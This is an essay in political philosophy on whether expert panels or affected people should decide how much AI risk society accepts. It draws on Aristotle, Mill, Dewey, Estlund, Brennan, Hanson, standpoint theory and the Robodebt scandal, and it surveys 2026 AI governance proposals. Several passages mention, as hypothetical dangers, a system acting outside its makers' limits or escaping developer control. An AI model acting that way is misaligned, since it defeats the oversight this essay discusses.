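# Affected people's knowledge of their own interests as an objection to expert rule over AI risk

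## What expert rule over AI risk would mean, and the objection to it

Under expert rule over AI risk, people chosen for their knowledge of the technology have the final say on how much danger from AI everyone else will live with. Some defend it by arguing that hardly anyone else understands these systems. The objection, which is much older than AI, is that the people affected know their own interests in a way that experts do not. People usually express it with the proverb that only the wearer knows where the shoe pinches.

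Suppose a company is partway through training a new AI system. Training is the long and expensive computation in which a system acquires its abilities. Tests on an early version suggest that the finished system could help someone carry out a large cyberattack, or could itself act outside the limits its makers set. Someone has to decide whether to continue the training.

That person needs answers to three questions. The first is how likely the harm is and how large it would be, and the answer is a risk estimate. The second is how much risk is worth running for the benefit the system would bring. That depends on risk tolerance, meaning how much risk a person or group would accept for a given benefit. The third is who would bear the harm and who would gain. The choice is therefore also a distributive trade-off, because both going on and stopping make some people better off at the expense of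 others.

People can agree on the size of a risk and still disagree about whether to take it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all the engineers agree that continuing the training carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident that does $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 million. Suppose they also agree that the finished system would bring benefits worth $200 million. The training should go on, by a wide margin, if the decision rests only on a sum of expected values. But in that sum, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $10 million. Plenty of people don't feel that way about their own money, which is why they buy insurance at prices above their expected loss. The sum also leaves out who gains and who loses. If the $200 million goes to the company and its customers, and the damage falls on hospitals that never bought the product, the patients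 can accept every figure and still object. Better testing might change the 1 in 1,000 estimate, but it would not settle what the company owes the patients.

### Advising, vetoing and deciding

Political theorists call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy". In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund derived the word from the Greek for knowledge and argued mainly against John Stuart Mill's proposal to give every citizen a vote and the better educated more than one. The definition in *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* covers Mill's scheme and a harsher one, in which only people who pass a competence test may vote.

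Expert rule over AI risk would be narrower than either. It would move one class of decisions to people with one kind of competence, and nobody would lose a vote in a general election. So the debate about epistocracy applies only in part, and *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* sets aside the question of how far expert authority should reach on single issues such as climate change. But the paper uses a distinction from the political theorist Alfred Moore that does apply. "Master" knowledge is knowledge of what is good for the community, and "subordinate" knowledge is skill at a particular task. Moore's example is a general, who knows how to go to war but not whether to. An engineer who can estimate what a training run will produce is in the same position, but expert rule would also have the engineer decide whether to go ahead with the run.

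How far experts rule depends on what they may do, and in many arrangements they only advise. Under an executive order of September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California convened experts, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political philosopher Rob Reich, to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Elected politicians still make the law. Companies also use experts as advisers. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Tucker Carlson in 2025 that philosophers and ethicists inform the code of behaviour for the company's models, but that he and the board decide what goes into it. "The person you should hold accountable is me," he said, according to Fortune (2025).

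A veto is a stronger power, but a panel with a veto can only stop a training run, not order one. The limit on risk is therefore the lower of the panel's and the company's, and neither need match what the people exposed would accept. Full expert rule begins when the experts' approval of a run is also binding.

Recent American proposals mostly give the veto to political appointees or judges rather than experts. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending bills, describes one that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Another would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a bill that splits the decision between the Department of Commerce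 and a court. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside expert evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the department within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal judge to order a halt.

### The case for expert rule

The case for expert rule is that judging whether a half-trained system is dangerous takes technical competence that few people have. Some errors may be irreversible, so the usual democratic remedy of noticing a mistake and voting the other way next time could come too late. Most people also know little about how these systems work and have no good reason to spend years finding out.

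AI developers, and not only opponents of the industry, worry about irreversible error. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin 2026) notes that developers warn of some chance that continued rapid development will end in serious harm or even human extinction. Estlund ultimately rejects epistocracy, but he grants that it is natural to think that if some political outcomes are better than others, some citizens are presumably better than others at bringing the good ones about.

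Aristotle answered Plato that a large group which includes the wise may decide better than the wise do alone, since the others add things the wise have missed. Estlund accepts this, but argues that it is a reason to let the others speak, not a reason to let them vote. The wise could hear everybody out and then decide among themselves. A defender of expert rule over AI can likewise propose that experts consult nurses, programmers and people who live near data centres about what they fear and want, but leave the final decision to those who understand the machines. Anyone who thinks that affected people (those whose lives a decision could make better or worse) should have more than a hearing has to explain why consultation isn't enough.

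However, this case is incomplete, because all of its premises about competence concern the risk estimate. Estlund remarks that less would follow about authority if expertise were only technical, and he grants his imagined rulers moral and practical wisdom as well, purely to make the argument he opposes as strong as possible. Advocates of expert rule over AI cannot assume that wisdom, because a record in machine learning is no evidence of it. Irreversibility does not complete the case either. It makes a good risk estimate more valuable, but how much benefit to give up to avoid an irreversible loss is a question of risk tolerance.

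### Who sets the limits in late 2026

AI developers currently make most of the decisions about AI risk. Each leading company has written its own safety framework, listing the dangers that would lead it to add safeguards or stop. The European Union has a law, the AI Act. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, the federal government has so far relied on developers' promises.

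The best known of these is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the heads of the main AI firms signed at the end of September 2026. In early December, officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) to set dates. According to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report in The Standard, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, by which time each "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The external auditor is a real addition, but the accord leaves the decision to train with the company, and the standards in the timetable are internal.

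Three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are also building a standards body together. OpenAI confirmed the plan on September 15, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that it is modeled on the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers. Unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* say the companies hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Austin objects that the brokers' body works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the AI body would have no equivalent overseer.

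Abroad, six governments and ten companies have signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, pledging some independent testing, early warnings, and the shutdown of systems that go wrong. When BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared, the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce the pledges.

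There is less binding law, though it is growing. California has statutes on the safety of the most advanced models, and Newsom recently signed a bill that creates a framework for independent bodies to assess them. The recommendations he unveiled on November 18 go much further. Under them, the state rather than the companies would set the baseline standards, and it could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. Random Lengths News describes these as proposals, and they are not yet law.

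The main AI bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which contains the emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). At the end of November, one of its two original sponsors was rewriting it to widen incident reporting and add audit requirements (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats won both houses in the November elections, but a Republican president can still veto what they pass, so the content and timing of any federal law are uncertain.

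### Executives and experts

None of this amounts to expert rule. The decision to go ahead usually belongs to a chief executive or a board. They may know a lot about AI, and they employ people who know more, but they have the final say because investors and directors appointed them, not because of their technical knowledge.

The difference matters because much of the present criticism is aimed at executives. Austin complains that a handful of executives and officials settle matters of great consequence in private meetings, with no political accountability and every financial incentive to speed up. If a panel of university scientists who own no shares, hold secure posts and meet in public replaced the executives, the complaints about money and secrecy would no longer apply. Some critics of the companies would then be content, which means they want expert rule. (Austin would probably not be,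 since she also asks that governance be representative.) Estlund makes the same substitution when he stipulates that his knowers do what they think best for the whole political community. The shoe argument is that people know best how a policy affects them and should therefore share in deciding it. To be an objection to expert rule, and not just to conflicts of interest, it has to work against the disinterested panel too.

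A remark Altman made in October 2026 shows the kind of judgment at stake, whoever makes it. When Politico's technology newsletter, Decoded, asked him how OpenAI differed from Anthropic, he answered that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", as quoted by Reuters in The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks*. He said he would not trade those benefits for a guarantee of no major hacks, misuse or scams, because people will do "orders of magnitude more" good with AI than harm.

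That last claim is an estimate, and a person in Altman's position may be well placed to make it. Deciding from that estimate what the world should accept means choosing a risk tolerance on behalf of several billion people. Knowing how language models work does not make someone better than a retired bus driver at judging how many scams the benefits are worth. The reported remarks also leave out the trade-off between the people who are harmed and the people who benefit. A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written scam is not compensated when students learn calculus from a chatbot, however many students do.

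Altman did exclude "the really catastrophic risks", as quoted in Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things*. Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (2026) reports that he gave a serious loss of control to AI as an example. Deciding which harms are tolerable and which are catastrophic is another judgment of the same kind. The pollster Adam Carlson, one of many angry critics in Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026), complained that Altman had not specified which bad things he meant.

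Altman was arguing against the idea that "a single lab in San Francisco" should hold the technology and hand out its benefits, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off", so it would be unfair to read his remark as a claim to rule. In August he had told another interviewer that people should "deeply control the future" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). He would presumably dislike giving a panel of experts the final say as much as any democrat does. But access to a tool doesn't give people a say over its dangers. A woman who can use ChatGPT however she likes still has no control over whether a stranger's AI agent breaks into her bank.

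Anthropic has made similar judgments. Its draft bill would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, close at hand, and large enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts stresses that this is an early and private draft, and Congress would have to pass it, so elected representatives would have the last word on the figures. But no test of a model can show why the threshold should be 50 people rather than 5 or 500.

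### The objection

The objection to expert rule is that technical experts have no special knowledge of how much risk the people affected would accept or how they would want it shared out, even though experts can judge better than others how likely a harm from AI is and how large it would be. On this view, the people affected should share in deciding a policy because they know best how it would affect their own lives.

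The shoe argument differs from Estlund's own objections to epistocracy, which are reasons to distrust a claim to superior knowledge. He argues that reasonable people disagree about who counts as wise, so no group can justify its power to everyone else by pointing to its wisdom. He also argues that an educated group may share biases that cancel out the benefit of its education. The shoe argument is easier to test because it is a claim about what the affected people know.

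Several kinds of evidence and argument bear on the objection. Whether knowing one's own interests gives one a claim to decide, or only a claim to be asked, is a philosophical question. Economists can hold the facts about a risk fixed in a model and change only the values. If the recommended amount of risk hardly changed, the objection would lose most of its practical importance. Surveys can show whether experts and the public want different things. Psychological studies test the premise that people know their own interests, which is less certain than the proverb suggests. Field experiments and case studies can show whether decisions improve when local people share in making them. Some recent attempts to consult the public on AI, including citizens' assemblies (groups drawn by lot that hear evidence and deliberate), come closest to directly testing whether people who don't understand a technology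 can still work out how much risk from it they would accept.

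## The argument that the wearer knows where the shoe pinches

An early version of the shoe argument appears in Book III of the *Politics*, where Aristotle answers an objection to letting ordinary citizens elect officials and judge their conduct. The objection was that, just as only a doctor can tell whether another doctor treated a patient well, only people who understand government should choose and judge those who govern. Aristotle replied that in some arts the maker is not the best judge of the product. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook.

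But the guest judges the meal after eating it, and he doesn't cook. Aristotle limited the people's role in a similar way. He approved of an arrangement he credited to the Athenian lawgiver Solon, under which the people elected officials and called them to account but did not hold office individually.

Two chapters earlier, Aristotle had also warned that most people judge badly in their own case when they dispute who should get what. The rich think their greater wealth entitles them to more of everything, and free citizens think their equal freedom entitles them to an equal share of everything. The warning matters for AI because decisions about its risks also trade some people's interests against others'. A translator who may lose her work to AI knows better than an engineer what the loss would do to her, but that doesn't make her a good judge of what everyone else should give up to prevent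 it.

Mill's main concern in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) was how people's interests are protected. He called each person "the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests". He thought the British politicians of his day sincerely wanted to help the working classes. But those classes had no part in government, and Mill doubted that a single leading member of either House saw any merit in the workers' view of strikes. People who had studied the question, he wrote, knew that the workers had a case. He explained that rulers tend to overlook the interests of people who are not there to defend them, and that when rulers do consider those interests, they see them differently from the people concerned.

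Mill claimed only that workers were sometimes as near the truth as their employers, so his argument doesn't require people to be infallible about their own interests. It does require them to have some power, because he thought that no amount of goodwill makes it safe to take away people's ability to protect themselves. His evidence for this is loose, because he compares Greek cities with Persian provinces, and Switzerland, Holland and England with absolute monarchies, and these places differed in much more than who had a say. He didn't think the power had to be equal, since he proposes giving educated people extra votes in the same book. To protect an interest, a person needs enough power to make others pay attention, which can be less than an equal share.

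The shoe comparison comes from John Dewey's *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). Dewey was replying to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who had compared the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row and preferred to leave government to capable administrators. The wearer, Dewey wrote, "knows best that it pinches and where it pinches", but he allowed that the shoemaker may be the better judge of the remedy. Taken alone, that sentence is a weak objection to expert rule, because the wearer can report the problem and still leave the repair to the shoemaker. Dewey also wrote that government by experts becomes an oligarchy unless the masses can "inform the experts as to their needs", which a well-run survey might let them do.

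However, Dewey limited what the shoemaker may decide. He thought that the skill of experts lies in discovering and publishing the facts on which policies depend, not in framing the policies or carrying them out. The public, he thought, needs to be able to judge how the results of research bear on common concerns, but not to do the research itself. The political scientist Robert Dahl later drew a similar line for nuclear weapons. In the case of AI, an engineer knows how to train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but Dewey would not have left it to the engineer to decide whether a system that refuses 99 out of 100 such requests is safe enough to release.

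### The argument in steps

The argument that emerges from these texts runs as follows.

1. A good decision about a risk needs facts about how the possible outcomes would bear on the people who have to live with them.
2. The affected people hold facts of this kind that experts lack.
3. Decision-makers use these facts reliably only if the people who hold them have power over the decision.
4. So a good decision about a risk needs the affected people to have power over it.

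Few defenders of expert rule would reject premise 1. Even someone who decides by adding up expected gains and losses needs to know what counts as a loss, and for whom.

Premise 2 is often stated in a stronger form, that each person is the best judge of his or her own interests. Political theorists call this the "best judge" principle. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* abandons it because people talk themselves out of interests they lack the will to pursue and are too optimistic about their own risks. The paper proposes a weaker "necessary interlocutor" principle instead. Other people may judge my interests better than I do overall, but they still have to discuss those interests with me, because I know things about my circumstances and my state of mind that they don't. In one of the paper's examples, a patient who is afraid of intravenous treatment may not seek treatment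 at all. A doctor who never asks about this fear may choose a therapy that fails this patient, even if it works for everyone else.

The shoe argument needs only the weaker principle, since premise 2 is that affected people hold some of the relevant facts, not that they hold all of them or weigh them well. But the weaker principle also demands less of those who decide, because premises 1 and 2 alone show only that somebody should ask the people affected. Premise 3 is needed to conclude that they should have power, which could mean a vote on each decision, a veto, or only the ability to dismiss the people who decide.

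### Where it hurts and how much it matters

Affected people have two kinds of knowledge that bear on a risk. The first is knowledge of where a harm is felt. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to freeze accounts that show signs of fraud. A home carer who lives from one weekly wage to the next knows that if her account were frozen on a Thursday, she couldn't buy petrol to visit her clients on Friday. The bank's engineers are unlikely to think of this themselves, but they would know it once she told them.

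She may also know how many wrongful freezes she would accept to avoid one theft of her savings. Knowledge of how much a harm matters compared with other things is harder to pass on. Her answer may depend on how the bank words the question, and she may not have one until she has thought about it for a while.

Few people know where a particular harm will be felt, but everyone has some view of how much it matters to them, so a decision-maker should learn these two things in different ways. In *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery*, López-Guerra (2021) defends a lottery that would exclude everyone from each election except a random sample of citizens, who would learn about the options and then vote. Because the sample initially has the same make-up as the population, it should weigh harms roughly as the population would if it were better informed. But suppose the sample has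 500 members, and 1 person in 1,000 runs a dialysis machine at home. The chance that the sample contains no such person is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. If the question is how many AI-caused power cuts to tolerate, the sample probably lacks a fact that any dialysis patient could have supplied. An open invitation to give evidence would be more likely to bring it in.

Some well-known defences of democracy rely mainly on pooling what people know about solutions. The political theorist Hélène Landemore gives the example of a community working out how to reduce muggings on a bridge. Fuerstein (2019), in *Epistemic Democracy Without Truth*, points out that everyone in this example already agrees on the goal, whereas in most political disputes people's own judgments help determine what counts as a problem and as a good solution. AI risk resembles the bridge example in that almost nobody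 wants a catastrophe, but that agreement doesn't settle how many years of medical progress to give up for a lower chance of one.

### Asking people and then deciding

The obvious reply to premise 3 is that experts could collect both kinds of knowledge and then decide by themselves. Estlund suggests that the wise might hear everybody out and then vote alone. He adds that people without a vote would still have good reason to speak up if the rulers acted on what they heard. His version depends on the rulers listening, whereas other writers have designed procedures that would tie the decision to what people say.

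One such procedure is "government by simulated oracle", which the philosopher Jason Brennan described in *Against Democracy* (2016). It is milder than his proposal in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, where he argued that citizens have a right to have competent people exercise any political power over them, and that usually only the competent should vote. Under the simulated oracle, everyone takes part. Each citizen states a policy preference, answers a quiz on basic political facts and gives demographic details such as income, sex and race. Statisticians then estimate how preferences change with quiz scores among otherwise similar people. They use this to calculate what the population would want if everyone had scored full marks, and the government follows that result instead of the population's actual preference.

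To illustrate the calculation, suppose a thousand citizens consider whether a company may release an AI agent that could do the jobs of 600 of them.

| Group | Number | Share in favour | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs, passed the quiz | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Exposed jobs, failed | 540 | 30% | 162 |
| Other jobs, passed | 200 | 70% | 140 |
| Other jobs, failed | 200 | 60% | 120 |

In an ordinary vote the release fails, with 452 in favour out of 1,000. The simulated oracle assumes that all 600 exposed workers would think like the 60 of them who passed the quiz, and that the other 400 people would think like the 200 of them who passed. That gives 300 plus 280, or 580 in favour, so the release goes ahead.

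The procedure has in effect replaced 540 workers with copies of 60 of their colleagues. If those 60 differ from the rest in some way that the form left out, such as having savings to live on, the result is what people with savings want, not what the other 540 would want if they knew more. Brennan wants to remove ignorance and leave values alone, but the answers alone don't show whether a difference of opinion comes from ignorance or from values. The legal scholar Ilya Somin suggests in Reason that the biggest shortcoming of epistocracy may be that nobody has the knowledge to make it work well, and this looks like an example.

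The economist Robin Hanson divides the work differently in a system he calls futarchy. His slogan is that people should vote on values but bet on beliefs. Voters elect representatives, who define a numerical measure of national welfare that officials will calculate later. Speculators then bet on what the measure will be if a proposal passes and, separately, if it fails. Once the proposal has passed or failed, the organisers cancel the bets that assumed the opposite. Suppose a contract pays $1 for each point on the welfare index ten years from now, and the proposal is a ban on some kind of AI agent. If the contract trades at $63 on condition that the ban passes and at $60 on condition that it fails, speculators expect the ban to raise welfare, and it becomes law. Anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by correcting it, so nobody has to certify who the experts are.

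Futarchy is not fully expert rule, since voters keep control of the goal. Supporters of the shoe argument should find that attractive, because the public still decides how much things matter. But the public's representatives would have to decide this for every policy at once, before seeing any of the choices. They would have to write into the index how many emptied savings accounts are as bad as a one-year delay to a cancer drug. People would also find it hard to bring their knowledge of where a harm is felt into the market. The home carer could bet that the bank's freezing rule will lower welfare, but she has little money to stake, and she would win only if the index recorded missed visits.

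### Why asking may not be enough

One answer to the ask-then-decide reply is that experts who answer to nobody have little reason to act on what people tell them, or even to ask. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* cites experiments by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang on a game in which one player chooses how to divide money with another. When players can see both payoffs, many accept a slightly smaller sum so that the other person gets much more. The experimenters then hid the other person's payoff, which players could reveal by pressing a button at no cost. More players chose the larger sum for themselves, and most of those who acted selfishly did not press the button. Standpoint theorists, who study how social position shapes what people know, have long argued that privileged groups avoid unwelcome knowledge in a similar way.

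The experiment is better evidence against company executives than against a disinterested panel. The players stood to gain from not knowing, while a salaried scientist who owns no shares does not gain in that way when a training run goes ahead. She might still want to avoid learning that a field she spent twenty years building has made other people's lives worse. But that is conjecture, and a game played for small sums of money does little to confirm it.

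The same paper also argues that excluding people as incompetent leads others to take what they say less seriously, whereas exclusion by lottery implies nothing about anyone. López-Guerra makes a related point in favour of his own scheme, which treats everyone as insufficiently informed at the start but able to learn. A panel on AI would presumably do less damage, because it would not brand anyone as generally incompetent. But it would be based on the idea that most people don't understand AI, and its members could easily dismiss an inconvenient complaint on the same grounds.

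People often take account of others who have no power over them, so premise 3 would be false if it said that experts never listen without pressure. The word "reliably" makes the premise weaker and more plausible, because the concern is then what happens when experts would rather not hear. Power over the experts protects the affected people in that situation. They could have this protection without deciding every case if they could dismiss the panel, as Aristotle's citizens could call their officials to account.

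Another difficulty is that somebody has to choose the questions. Farrell (2013), in *Some Microfoundations for Pragmatist Democracy*, notes that a political system can deal with only a few of the problems it might take up, and that choosing them is itself a political decision. The same is true of choosing what goes into Brennan's quiz, Hanson's index or any panel's questionnaire. A panel might ask hospital patients how many hours of AI-related disruption a year they would accept in return for faster diagnosis. The patients could answer carefully without ever being able to say that the intensive care unit should not depend on the system at all.

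Elections have this framing problem too. Farrell thinks that competition between parties can keep the choice of issues roughly in line with what voters want, but that American parties sometimes shape the agenda to frustrate majorities. The problem is therefore a reason to give affected people some control over the agenda, and a reason against any arrangement, democratic or not, in which a small group sets it alone.

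Dewey argued that as ruling experts become a class apart, they lose touch with the needs they are supposed to meet and in time stop being wise. Festenstein, in *Does Dewey have an “epistemic argument” for democracy?*, describes this as a pragmatic contradiction, because administrators who want to serve public needs defeat their own purpose by shutting the public out. He also points out that the argument is narrow, since it gives rulers who don't care about public needs no reason to share power.

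Another limit is that a panel could slow the drift Dewey called inevitable by rotating its members and consulting widely every year. An elected legislature can also drift, as Mill's account of Parliament and strikes shows. Dewey's better point may be that voting forces those who want power to discuss, consult and persuade first, so it brings about the consultation that the reply to premise 3 assumes will happen.

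A defender of expert rule could accept all these answers and propose a panel that publishes its evidence, takes questions from the public, changes its membership often and loses office if it ignores what it hears. The panel would still set the acceptable level of risk, but it would now learn what affected people know, so the shoe argument gives little reason to oppose it. Someone who still objects must have a reason other than the panel's lack of knowledge. A neighbour who correctly predicts that I would lend him my car should still ask before he takes it, and accept a refusal, because the car is mine. Whether a society's risks belong to its members in the same way is a moral question that facts about how those risks affect them cannot settle.

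### Harms nobody has experienced

The examples so far involve familiar harms, such as frozen accounts and lost work. But nobody has experienced the dangers that worry AI developers most, such as a loss of control over an advanced AI system, and nobody would survive human extinction to describe it. This threatens premise 2, which depends on affected people knowing something that experts don't.

Aristotle's guest and Dewey's wearer both learn by using the thing they judge. Dewey extended this idea to politics in general, and wanted societies to treat policies as working hypotheses and revise them in light of their consequences. Fuerstein reads Dewey as holding that a policy succeeds if people remain satisfied with it when they reflect on its results. Fuerstein's example is same-sex marriage in the United States, which Americans opposed by 60% to 31% in 2004 and supported by 61% to 31% in 2019.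 He argues that the case for equality had been the same since the 1960s, and that people changed their minds because they experienced a society in which gay people had more rights. People could not learn from experience in this way if a policy led to human extinction.

People can still know something about where a harm would be felt without having experienced it. A pharmacist in a remote town has never been through an AI-directed cyberattack, but she knows that the town has one supplier, one road and about four days' stock of insulin. She knows what such an attack would hit, though not how likely it is. This knowledge is useful when a new danger would do its damage through familiar systems such as power, money, medicine and food. It doesn't help in planning for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because no one needs local knowledge to see who would be harmed.

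People can have some knowledge of how much a harm matters to them without having experienced it. They decide how much risk of death to accept when they agree to surgery or take a job on an oil rig. A mother knows roughly what she would give up to make her children safer, and an engineer's expertise gives him no special insight into that. He is better at estimating the risk, but he hasn't experienced an AI catastrophe either, and the lack of precedent weakens his advantage. Still, the mother's knowledge is less reliable here than it is for familiar risks. Few people have practice comparing a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe with a lower electricity bill, and psychologists have found that people often mispredict how even ordinary events will affect them.

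The lack of precedent makes rule by the public harder, too. Farrell argues that democratic debate solves problems badly when a large, well-entrenched group denies that the problem exists, and he gives global warming as an example. Floods and heatwaves might eventually change some of those people's minds. If a danger gives no warning until it is too late, voters who doubt it have no such experience to learn from. This is a good reason to give experts more influence over the risk estimate, though not over how much risk to accept.

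Extinction is a problem for the ask-then-decide schemes as well. Brennan's quiz needs an agreed set of correct answers, and researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. Hanson's markets fail because speculators can spend their winnings only if they survive. Suppose a project would raise the welfare index from 60 to 66 if it went well, but had a 10% chance of killing everyone, which counts as 0. The expected value of the index is 0.9 × 66, or 59.4, so by the voters' own measure the project is slightly worse than doing nothing. But if the market holds everyone's stakes until the contract pays out, a speculator has no reason to care about the outcomes in which nobody collects. He will pay close to $66, and the market price will favor the project.

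### Who counts as affected

The shoe argument gives power to "the affected people" without settling who they are. The political theorist Robert Goodin addressed this problem in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A group cannot vote on who belongs to it without first knowing who may vote. A common solution is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects.

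Goodin showed that the principle of giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision is circular if "affected" means actually affected, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and what it decides depends on who votes. If a developer abandons a training run, a fisherman in Senegal may never notice. If the run goes ahead and produces a system that disrupts shipping, he is badly affected, but by then the vote is over. Goodin therefore argued that the principle must cover everyone a decision might possibly affect, given all the options that could have come up. For most decisions, that means nearly everyone in the world. Where such a large electorate is impractical, he discussed limiting what a smaller group may decide or making it compensate the outsiders it harms.

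This conclusion is close to literally true of advanced AI, though it can look exaggerated for the many political decisions that have only slight effects abroad. A system trained in California can reach almost anyone with an internet connection, and the effects of losing control of it would not stop at a border. Americans make up about 4% of the people exposed, and American voters make up less. Mill's reasoning about Parliament also applies to these voters. However well they wish foreigners, they will tend to overlook the interests of people who have no representative. Replacing a panel of American experts with the American electorate would therefore meet the objection only for Americans.

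But a world electorate would create a new problem for premise 3. Suppose an AI system would make life slightly more convenient for 3 billion people and take away the livelihoods of 2 million. The 2 million know most about the harm, but they would cast less than 0.1% of the votes. Mill wanted people to have enough power to make others pay attention, and one vote among several billion doesn't give them that. A veto for every badly affected group would, but with enough such groups almost nothing could go ahead. The more people are affected, the less a simple vote protects the ones who know where the shoe pinches, so they would have to rely on legal rights, compensation or a guaranteed hearing.

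Future people raise a harder problem, since nobody can ask them anything. Anyone who speaks today for people who will be alive in 2150 has to judge what they would want, and a voter has no more firsthand knowledge of those lives than a machine-learning researcher does. If the harm is extinction, those people would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether preventing their existence damages their interests. A voter and a researcher may also care about future generations to different degrees, but that is a moral disagreement, and neither can settle it by appealing to what they know about their own lives.

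## Standpoint arguments about who sees AI harms

The shoe argument concerns what people know about their own lives. Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers and sociologists have developed since the 1970s, adds that people in a weak position can sometimes understand an arrangement better than the people who run it. The home carer whose bank froze her account knows what the freeze did to her week. By the third freeze, she may also have worked out that the staff on the phone can't overrule the software, and that accounts reopen within a day for customers who mention the regulator. These are facts about the bank that its managers may not know.

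This matters because the shoe argument leaves the risk estimate to the experts. That estimate includes how often a system goes wrong in use and whether anybody corrects it. If affected people see these things better than experts do, experts could be wrong even about the question they seemed best able to answer.

### What standpoint theorists claim

The idea began with Marxists, who thought workers were better placed than owners to understand capitalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, writers including the sociologists Dorothy Smith and Patricia Hill Collins and the philosopher Sandra Harding extended it to women and to other groups with little social or economic power. Collins wrote about Black women who had worked as servants in white American households. They saw up close how the family lived, and had little reason to share its flattering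 view of itself. Harding thought researchers should start from the lives of people at the bottom, because those lives raise questions that people at the top rarely need to ask.

Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, separated the claims that make up standpoint theory. The situated knowledge thesis is that people's position in a hierarchy of power shapes and limits what they know, including what they know from experience but couldn't easily put into words. A standpoint is a critical understanding of a social arrangement, reached by reflecting on one's position within it. A woman may reach a feminist standpoint by working out how her position affects what she and other people believe, but she doesn't hold one just by being a woman. The most disputed claim is the inversion thesis, that people whom others dismiss as uneducated or unreliable may know things that the privileged typically don't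 know, or would rather not know.

Wylie adds that everyone in the debate rejects the cruder view that oppressed people automatically know more. In the later *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, Wylie restates the theory so that any advantage depends on circumstances and holds only for particular problems. This is still a strong claim, and Wylie and Sismondo write in *Standpoint Theory* that its most controversial part is the idea that some positions can give people a privileged perspective, not merely a different one.

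People call an observer objective when she is detached, and a claim objective when the evidence supports it well. Wylie grants that detachment sometimes helps, but a detached observer can still be wrong. She credits some people with a political stake, such as feminist researchers in the social and life sciences, with reaching better-supported conclusions because they questioned what others took for granted. An expert panel whose members own no shares in AI companies has therefore removed one source of error but may have others.

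### The Australian debt notices

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. It used simple arithmetic and no machine learning, so its error is easy to follow. A person's benefit depended on their income each fortnight, but the tax office supplied yearly totals. When people did not produce old payslips, the government divided their yearly total by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

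Suppose a kitchen hand earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, and she gets a letter demanding money back.

The kitchen hand knew from her own working life that pay can arrive in bursts, which an official on a salary could easily forget. But someone who had seen only her own letter might assume that she had made a mistake. In 2017 volunteers began collecting recipients' stories on a website called #NotMyDebt, and people who compared them could see the same fault in case after case. The recipients had turned separate experiences into an explanation of how the scheme worked, which is roughly what standpoint theorists mean by achieving a standpoint.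 Their explanation was right, and they reached it while ministers were still defending the scheme. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion, against some 433,000 people.

But the recipients weren't the only ones who knew. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful, and the legal scholar Terry Carney, who sat on an appeals tribunal, ruled against such debts in 2017. Recipients also couldn't have estimated how many of the debts were false, because only the department had the records. So the case supports a modest form of the inversion thesis, in which people on the receiving end can find a fault that those in charge overlook or deny. It also suggests that the officials' main problem was unwillingness to listen, since the knowledge was available inside the government.

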